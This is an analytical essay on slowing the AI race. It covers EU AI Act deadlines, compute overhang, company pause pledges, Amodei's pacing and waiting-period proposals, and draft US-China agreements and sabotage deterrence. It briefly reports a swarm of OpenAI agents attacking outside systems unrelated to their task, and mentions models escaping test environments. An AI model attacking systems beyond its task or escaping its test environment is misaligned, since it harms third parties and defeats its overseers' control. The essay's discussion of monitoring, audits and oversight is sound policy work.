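The European Union's AI Act gives companies a reason to release models early. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, took effect on 2 August 2025. They include requirements to document the models and publish a summary of the training data. But under Article 111, models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), companies also don't have to retrain these older models or make them "unlearn" data where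 this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, though they must disclose and justify such cases.

*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, pointed out that companies unsure how the rules applied to modified models could reduce the problem by placing both the original and modified versions on the market before the deadline. The newsletter AI Advantage predicted in *The EU AI Act May Force an Early GPT-5 Release* that OpenAI would very likely release GPT-5 within days to beat the deadline.

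OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August (GSE, *OpenAI launches GPT-5 and opens access to all ChatGPT users*, 2025), five days too late for the exemption. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also missed it, coming out on 5 August. If the exemption had mattered much to these companies, they could presumably have launched a few days earlier. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in time, on 1 August, but nothing public connects that date to the law, and there is no good evidence that any company brought a release forward.

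The exemption was probably worth too little to justify rushing a model out and risking a bad launch. It lasts two years, and AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so the next model would have had to comply anyway. The European Commission also had no power to enforce the rules until August 2026.

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, create a stronger incentive to release systems early. If a private company puts a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that system indefinitely without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The EU has postponed the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into other products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The exemption's cutoff dates moved too, so companies have at least 16 more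 months to put exempt systems on the market.

Postponing one deadline also affects how companies treat the next. Pinsent Masons reports that business leaders asked for a two-year "clock-stop" before the 2025 rules began. They didn't get one for general-purpose models, but the later delay for high-risk systems shows that lobbying can work. Companies that expect a deadline to move have less reason to rush and less reason to prepare to comply.

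### The compute overhang

Opponents of an AI pause argue that it would lead to a dangerous jump in capabilities when it ended. Suppose governments ban more powerful training runs for two years while chip factories keep working. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, developers end the pause with 16 times as much. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, they add another factor of eight. The first training run after the pause could then be equivalent to one with 128 times the compute of the last run before it. Without a pause, developers would have made the same progress over several generations of models, and could have found problems in each before building the next.

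The nuclear testing moratorium gives this argument some support. The three countries that took part carried out 228 tests from 1955 to 1958 and 246 from 1959 to 1962, even though they tested only in the last 16 months of the second period. If they would otherwise have kept testing at their 1955–1958 average rate, they made up more than all the tests they missed. They made up only about 30 percent if they would have continued at the 1958 rate of 116 a year, but the rush before the moratorium had inflated that rate.

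Progress in other technologies has paused without jumping afterwards. The world land speed record rose from 301 miles per hour in 1935 to about 370 in 1939, then didn't change during the Second World War. Engineers developed the jet engine in those years, so a large unused capacity had built up by 1945. But in 1947 John Cobb raised the record only to 394, in the same car as before the war, and jet-powered cars didn't start to dominate the record until the 1960s. Few people had the money or a strong reason to build such a car sooner. Frontier AI developers have both the money and a strong reason to move quickly, so the nuclear case is probably the closer comparison.

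Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that the jump afterward would be limited. Most of the compute added during the pause would have existed anyway, and developers would have been using it all along. After a two-year pause, progress would be faster, but developers would at most catch up with where they would otherwise have been on that date, unless the pause somehow increased investment in chips or research.

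A pause would probably slow both growth in compute and algorithmic progress. Companies buy chips because they expect to make money from better models, and researchers learn which ideas work by testing them in large training runs. If compute doubled only once a year during the pause and algorithms improved half as fast, the combined increase after two years would be about 11-fold instead of 128-fold. Developers would also need time to turn the new compute into capability, since very large training runs often fail in ways that engineers discover only by trying them.

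The overhang is still a problem, because rapid progress after the pause leaves less time to notice that something is going wrong. It could also bring in new competitors. If only five companies can afford a dangerous training run at the start of the pause and 50 can by the end, the race may become harder to control. In an international agreement, the growth in compute also leaves less time to respond if one party breaks the agreement. Governments could reduce these problems by limiting chip production during the pause or lifting the restriction in stages.

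Whether the delay is worth the overhang depends mostly on how people use the time. In Gan's simulation, an early 12-month pause greatly reduced the risk despite the overhang, because safety research continued and Gan assumed that the danger would end once anyone finished the race. Without progress on safety during the pause, the overhang would be much harder to justify.

### What makes a rush large

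A company gains from rushing if p × v is greater than c, where p is the probability that the restriction will take effect and last, v is what the company would lose by doing the work after the restriction starts, and c is the extra cost of doing the work early. Suppose a cap on training runs would cost a company $2 billion, and bringing its next run forward would cost $600 million in rented chips and rushed engineering. The company should rush if it thinks the cap is more than 30 percent likely to take effect and last.

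A long notice period makes rushing cheaper because a company can order chips and plan a training run without paying extra for speed. But four years' notice led to no general rush to burn coal before the Acid Rain Program, while seven weeks were enough for 37 nuclear tests. Rushing therefore also depends on whether the work can be done early. Chips are easy to buy early. A training run is harder to do early because a company can't use next year's computing time now, though it can take chips away from customers or safety tests. Taking them from safety tests adds directly to the harm from racing. Research on new algorithms may be the hardest to hurry because nobody can plan when a discovery will happen.

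Exemptions for existing systems raise v, especially if they are permanent and the system will stay useful for years. An exemption is worth little for a frontier model that will be out of date within months. It would be worth far more if it covered whatever a company later built from that model, or if it covered data centres, which can run for a decade.

Both deterrence and the rush before a restriction starts depend on developers believing that the restriction will last. If they doubt it, they have less reason to rush, but they may spend the restricted period preparing for its collapse, as the Soviet Union did before September 1961. Making the rule less credible therefore doesn't solve the problem. A government can instead shorten the notice, as the United States did with the H20, or exempt only the systems that were already on the market when it first proposed the rule, so that developers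 gain nothing by hurrying after the proposal.

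## What AI companies have pledged and the national rules now proposed

AI companies can also restrict themselves by promising to stop at a certain level of danger. Such a promise requires no treaty, inspectors or notice period, but it doesn't bind anyone else. Most leading developers made such promises between 2023 and 2025, usually with exceptions, and Anthropic withdrew the best-known one in February 2026. Later that year the heads of several companies began calling for a slowdown across the industry.

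### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The signers asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to step in if the companies didn't agree quickly.

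No leading developer announced a pause. Perhaps nobody wanted to stop first, but other explanations fit about as well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so a six-month pause might have had little effect on its plans. Some developers also thought a pause would be useless. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period, he says, couldn't deceive anyone effectively or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling later ones.

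Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A company that has not built anything gains from a pause that stops the leaders, so his signature is weak evidence that he would have stopped if he had been ahead.

### Promises to stop, with exceptions

After the letter, companies made promises that would take effect only if their models reached a certain level of danger. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to stop training more capable ones if it didn't yet have the safeguards for the next level. In its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and not to further develop one whose risk was still "critical". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a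 model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

Such a promise barely constrains a company until a model reaches the limit. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the next level, and released it with tighter security and stronger filters to keep it from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The policy had set a deadline for Anthropic's engineers to build those safeguards, which is a modest deterrence benefit. But the safeguards were ready in time, so we can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have stopped without them.

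In later versions of their policies, the companies stated what would happen if rivals were less careful. The table compares Anthropic's policy of October 2024, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025.

| Company | What a rival would have to do | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while admitting the risk and urging the US government to regulate |
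| OpenAI | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after announcing it publicly and checking that this doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decide not to apply some of its own |

Anthropic reasoned that if someone else was already endangering the world, its own actions would add little to the danger. In Tan's model, the same reasoning leads both players to race to deploy AGI, however large the catastrophe might be. If every company reasons this way, they will all be only as careful as the least careful one.

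Conditional pledges can work well, as they did in Han and colleagues' model, but developers in that model faced a penalty for breaking them. The companies' policies contain no such penalty, and each company judges for itself whether a rival has been reckless enough to release it from its promise.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer committed it to pausing on its own. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for safety work. It still committed to delaying development, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

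Anthropic's main stated reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone. Anthropic also said that tests for dangerous capabilities had produced less clear results than it had hoped, that the political mood had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security without government help.

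This is the clearest case of a company giving up a restriction because its rivals weren't bound by one, but the evidence for that motive is the company's own account. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month, and a promise that might stop it from building better models would have been awkward for those investors. The promise was also becoming more burdensome as its models approached the higher danger levels. These explanations are hard to separate from the official one, since much of the harm to a company that restricts itself alone comes from losing customers and investors to rivals.

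If safety was the main reason, Anthropic should be willing to stop when everyone else has to. Its later support for legislation is some evidence of that willingness, though a company risks little by supporting a law that may never pass.

The withdrawal also makes future promises less useful. In the University of Chicago model, rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to going slower. Rivals have little reason to do so if the company can rewrite its policy whenever it becomes burdensome.

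### The calls to slow down

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would need coordination. Amodei also said he would like more time. He thought an agreement with China would be hard to enforce, and that the United States should instead stop selling it advanced chips. He expected the race would then be mainly between companies such as his and Hassabis's, and he was confident they could reach an agreement.

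On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means advancing more slowly than developers could, without stopping. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until the driver can turn the engine off. Another commentator in the same post supports the aim but has no idea how anyone would measure the speed.

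Amodei published his own call in September because AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

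Amodei proposed three steps, which could overlap. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make models safer.

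*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours. Such agreement commits them to little, but OpenAI went further. According to Parekh, it paused training its most capable models in September and disclosed the pause in an essay on 30 November.

OpenAI's pause is evidence against the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. But it followed an alarming failure of OpenAI's own agents, so a wish to fix its systems may explain the pause better than concern about the race. If OpenAI's rivals learned of the pause only two months later, it could not have encouraged them to stop at the time.

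### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and of the chip designer Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems;
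- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

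In Gan's model of three racing companies, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still decides how much of its compute goes to capability research and gains as much as before from going faster. The audits can reduce the danger only by leading companies to do more or better safety work. If the audits led every company to double the share of compute it uses for safety, from 5 to 10 percent, the companies would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 59 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 5 percent.

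The accord mentions that Congress could turn the four layers into law, but that would still leave each company free to choose its speed. A voluntary promise on speed would not help much either, since each company in the model would gain by breaking it.

Gan doesn't model how well the audits work. An outside auditor who found that a model had escaped from its test environment might persuade the board to delay it, which would slow the company a little. Auditors with experience inside the companies could also help to enforce a later speed limit. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so they may never learn whether their rivals have become more careful.

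American competition law is another obstacle to a joint slowdown, because companies that agree to develop a product more slowly may be breaking it. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. So the lack of a joint slowdown doesn't by itself show that the companies didn't want one.

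### Amodei's proposals for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026), writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, quotes several of them at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Parekh summarises the rest.

A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. Covering internal models matters in a race because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

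**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release and also block training inside the company. Parekh describes this principle, together with the last of the five, as close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret.

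**Embedded evaluators** from outside the company would have roughly the same access as an employee and would check whether safety measures work as the company describes. Bank supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way.

A proposed speed limit on self-improvement would require a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. The rule aims to stop AI systems from building ever better successors without human understanding. Amodei says they can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

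**Pacing the frontier.** An agency could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until its safety and security measures had improved to match. In September Amodei also considered limiting the compute companies use for capability research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum rules, lets states go further, and doesn't shield companies from lawsuits just because they comply. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would normally need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted new safety rules. OpenAI also called for shared limits on capability in an essay published the same day, but it proposed no government role, waiting period or enforcement.

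Lifland supports the first three principles and thinks waiting periods are promising, but would rather limit the compute used for AI research than rely on thresholds. He argues that any system based on judging how dangerous a model is will produce disputes, because the science of measuring risk is still poor. A compute limit is easier to check, but it doesn't reward a company for becoming safer.

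### How much time the waiting period would buy

Anthropic itself adopted a shorter wait. According to Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the company committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. This wording lets the company use the new model for safety research from the first day.

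Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026).

Lifland estimated how long such measures would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence. All the figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

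| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |
| Wait of 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

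The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only a little worse. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, a company that waits 60 days to use it does as much research as it would have done in 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days. If the new model would double research speed, the company loses 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows development most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei fears.

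Even so, the longer wait would gain about four months, a small part of the "extra year or two" in Amodei's September essay. Lifland also generously assumes the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. If it covered only models with significantly greater capabilities, a company could split a large advance into steps too small to count.

By Gan's rough estimate, halving capability research at all three companies would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to about 22 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. If only one company took about five weeks longer and its rivals didn't respond, the chance would fall by less than one percentage point. On these figures, the 14-day wait is useful mainly as a trial. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique.

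Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the offer. He had earlier compared the race to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei suggesting they slow to 50. He now thinks Amodei's proposal amounts to slowing to 85.

The Straits Times' report presents the gap between the 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier in November, and they had briefly fallen below the offer price. But the shares rose by about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors showed no alarm at a two-week wait. They might react differently to a 90-day wait that applied only to Anthropic.

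### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that a company was seeking rules that would serve its own interests. Trent had made a similar complaint in September, writing that slowing frontier AI development "functions like a moat" around the companies already at the frontier.

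Parts of the plan would favour established companies. Anthropic can afford evaluators, risk assessments and government tests more easily than a new competitor, and it has already begun working with evaluators. A capability threshold could also keep the leading companies ahead if they passed it before the law took effect.

The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it restricts a company that has just trained a much better model more than one still catching up with existing models. A company that expected to stay ahead would be choosing to reduce its own advantage. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain Amodei's refusal to let compliance protect companies from lawsuits.

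The rules could reduce the danger even if their supporters want them for the profits. In Gan's model, two racing companies create less risk than three, so a rule that kept out new competitors could make the race safer. Such a rule would also concentrate control of AI in fewer hands. Congress could reduce that problem by applying the expensive requirements only to the largest developers and letting a public agency choose the evaluators.

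### Whether competition with China requires lighter rules

A broader objection to domestic rules is that they would help China win the AI race. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it didn't become law. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States might lose the race without it. That year OpenAI also warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

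In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a country gains a lasting lead by dropping its rules, that the rules seriously slow innovation, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

Abiri disputes the first assumption, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals copy every advance within months, giving up safety for a burst of speed gains very little. But Epoch AI estimates that American companies kept a lead of several months from 2023 to 2025, even though no single advance stayed exclusive for long. Fast copying also weakens the case for slowing down, because a country that does so can lose its lead quickly.

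On the second assumption, Abiri draws largely on research finding that environmental rules usually do little harm to competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. Clear rules may also help AI companies by reducing uncertainty. This argument is a good defence of risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which take some staff time but needn't hold up research for long. It doesn't justify a waiting period or a capability threshold, because those are meant to slow development.

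Abiri's third reply is the most convincing. A country that removes its safeguards exposes itself to mistakes by its own companies, to criminals who misuse their models and, eventually, to systems that nobody can control. Building such a system before China does would not protect anyone. But domestic rules offer limited protection against misuse if people can download a foreign model with similar abilities for free a few months later.

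Chinese developers are regulated too, so it is wrong to contrast regulated American companies with unregulated Chinese ones. Since 2023, China has required companies to submit many generative AI services for a security assessment before offering them to the public. Those rules deal largely with political content and do little to limit the development of dangerous capabilities.

The China argument is therefore weak against rules that make companies more careful without delaying them much, and much stronger against long delays. Amodei's waiting period falls somewhere in between. If it worked like a complete American halt of four months, Gan's two-country model implies that a follower six months behind would close about half the gap. Amodei's waiting period and capability thresholds also resemble the restriction to older models and the monthly risk ceiling in that model. Both of those backfired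 because most of the delay they caused came late, at least if the danger ended as soon as one country finished.

In November Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states such as China must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so domestic rules can't be enough without an agreement with China. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. But even Amodei's extra year or two is more than a lead of six to nine months would allow if China kept going at full speed. The 12-month halt that Gan's model allows equals only the low end of Amodei's range.

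In December Amodei said he would support a pause if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against delays by the United States alone, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). This is closer to Lifland's position than the November essay was, but Amodei and Lifland still disagree about who should stop first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. By the earlier calculation, the United States would lose a little under a third of a six-month lead if it halted for two months.

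## International agreements designed to restrain without provoking a race

Amodei and Lifland now say that a long pause would have to include China, and researchers have drafted agreements that would bind both the United States and China. The drafts differ over whether to stop AI development or only slow it, and over what would make a government keep its word.

### A ban on large training runs

The most complete draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The main limits apply to training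 computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an official list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

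The upper limit on training compute is low, at about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting compute instead.

Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the upper limit, so smaller groups could stay where they were. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and check that nobody used them for banned training. Existing AI services could keep running.

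Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition. If any country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks, seizure of its chips or military strikes. Under the draft, members should not retaliate against such actions, which would be a difficult condition for a nuclear power to accept.

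The difficulty of hiding thousands of chips would be the main thing deterring a government from cheating. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. The agreement would stop unrestricted rivals from catching up, at least while the coalition could enforce it. The coalition could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would reduce the compute overhang. Countries outside the agreement would have the same reason to make their own chips that China has now, but they would lack China's resources.

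The draft is weaker on suspicious sites that a country hasn't declared. Inspecting such a site requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. If American satellites spotted a possible secret data centre in China and China vetoed a visit, the United States would have to drop the matter or punish China based on its own intelligence.

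The draft also does little to prevent a rush before it takes effect. A company that finished a huge model the week before could keep running it and train it further by up to a tenth of the main limit. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information. Arms control has usually worked this way, but a staged approach would give everyone plenty of notice. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. An early cut-off date for exempt models would reduce the rush to train them but not the stockpiling.

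### Checking what researchers are working on

Limits on training computation would lose their effect over time without limits on research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that now takes 100 times the legal limit to train could be trained within the limit after about four years. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on methods for evading inspection. Research on specialised uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

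Research is much harder to inspect than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small, and the draft agreement leaves groups twice that size unmonitored. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas work at scale.

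Scher lists 28 ways to uncover forbidden research or make it less likely. Governments could reward whistleblowers and offer their families asylum, interview researchers, station auditors inside AI companies, have AI systems review the companies' code, and run sting operations. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could keep track of many of them. The precedents are mixed. The American securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, but no country has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a short-notice inspection of another.

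Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, a decade under the ban would bring at most as much progress as one ordinary year. Progress would probably fall by less, because the remaining researchers would presumably try the most promising ideas first. AI systems may also be doing much of the research by the time an agreement starts. Inspectors could monitor those systems more closely than would be acceptable with people, but a government could copy them onto hidden chips without recruiting any scientists.

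A research ban would slow rivals who would otherwise catch up through better algorithms, but it would drive some of the remaining research into secrecy. Each government would have to accept some uncertainty about how much research the other was doing.

### Plan A: a pause and then a restart

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement that allows AI development to resume. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

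Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how the plan would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The project estimates they could find 98.5 percent of these. The governments then move the chips to data centres that both sides can audit. In the early 2030s, companies resume training stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, keep it in heavily guarded data centres, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

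The plan is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

According to the project, China would agree because it shares some of the same fears and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Washington might find the plan hard to accept because a tie would end the US lead. Equal ceilings would remove most of the reason to race while the agreement lasted, and raising them gradually would avoid a single jump at the end.

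Cheating would be unattractive mainly because it would take so long to succeed. If China hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips and used them for a military AI project, the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That figure may be optimistic. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, a project with 1.5 percent of the leader's compute would take about four years to match a leader that had stopped completely. The longer estimate requires assuming that the agreement slows algorithmic progress a great deal, that a small secret team can't keep up the old pace, or that a decisive advantage takes much more than catching up. Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about covert programmes while they were writing, and *Additional research for Plan A* says they remain substantially uncertain.

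Plan A would immediately make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public. *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives two main reasons: governments and companies would make better decisions, and both would find it harder to abuse their power. Publication would also avoid a problem that Carlsmith sees in any agreement under which rival countries approve each other's next steps. To judge whether an American model was safe, an international body might need to know exactly how it worked. If some of the body's staff were secretly working for China, that information would soon reach Beijing and could help a hidden programme there. Plan A would leave few secrets to leak, but the leader would have to give up its advantage in algorithms from the start.

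The drawback of publishing research openly is that hidden programmes could use it too. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. The reply was that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would happen if only Washington and Beijing knew of such an algorithm, since each could then run it in secret. If the algorithm exists, neither publishing it nor limiting it to two governments would work well, which is a good argument for slowing the research that might lead to it.

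A badly run pause could leave the world worse off. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that governments might use up their political support and the front-runner's head start while a compute overhang builds up. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown would probably be better than none.

None of these measures could start immediately. The monitoring technology for Plan A's data centres would take an estimated one to two years to prepare. In the July 2026 open letter, AI company employees asked for work of this kind but, as Fortune (2026) reported, did not yet ask any company to slow down.

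### The threat of sabotage

Rival governments might restrain each other without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers may soon face mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a term modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to building a superintelligence that could dominate its rivals, they would sabotage the project. They might start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to start such a project.

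*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that because each side in a race wants to slow the other down, both will slow down when both are able to do so. The advantage is that no unrestricted rival is left to catch up, and neither side has to trust the other.

One objection is that governments can't tell when to act, because an AI project gives no clear signal like a missile launch. Developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and satellites may not detect an advance in algorithms. A government could easily attack a harmless project or wait until a dangerous one had succeeded.

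The threat could also cause the haste it is meant to prevent. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance each month of discovering and stopping a project. A project that takes 12 months has a 28 percent chance of finishing. If the developers skip enough safety work to finish in six months, the chance rises to 53 percent. They would also have reason to hide the project or build it underground. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

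Accused of advocating attacks, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are describing a situation that may arise anyway, much as Cold War strategists did with nuclear deterrence. They think it can be kept stable with care. Their suggestions include making clear in advance how sabotage would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. These precautions are sensible, but inspections and agreed boundaries are most of what an arms control treaty would contain.

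The threat of sabotage is therefore more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. Under MIRI's draft, a government could point to an undeclared data centre or a training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is a much clearer reason to act than a suspicion that someone's research is advancing too quickly.

### Sharing the benefits with a laggard

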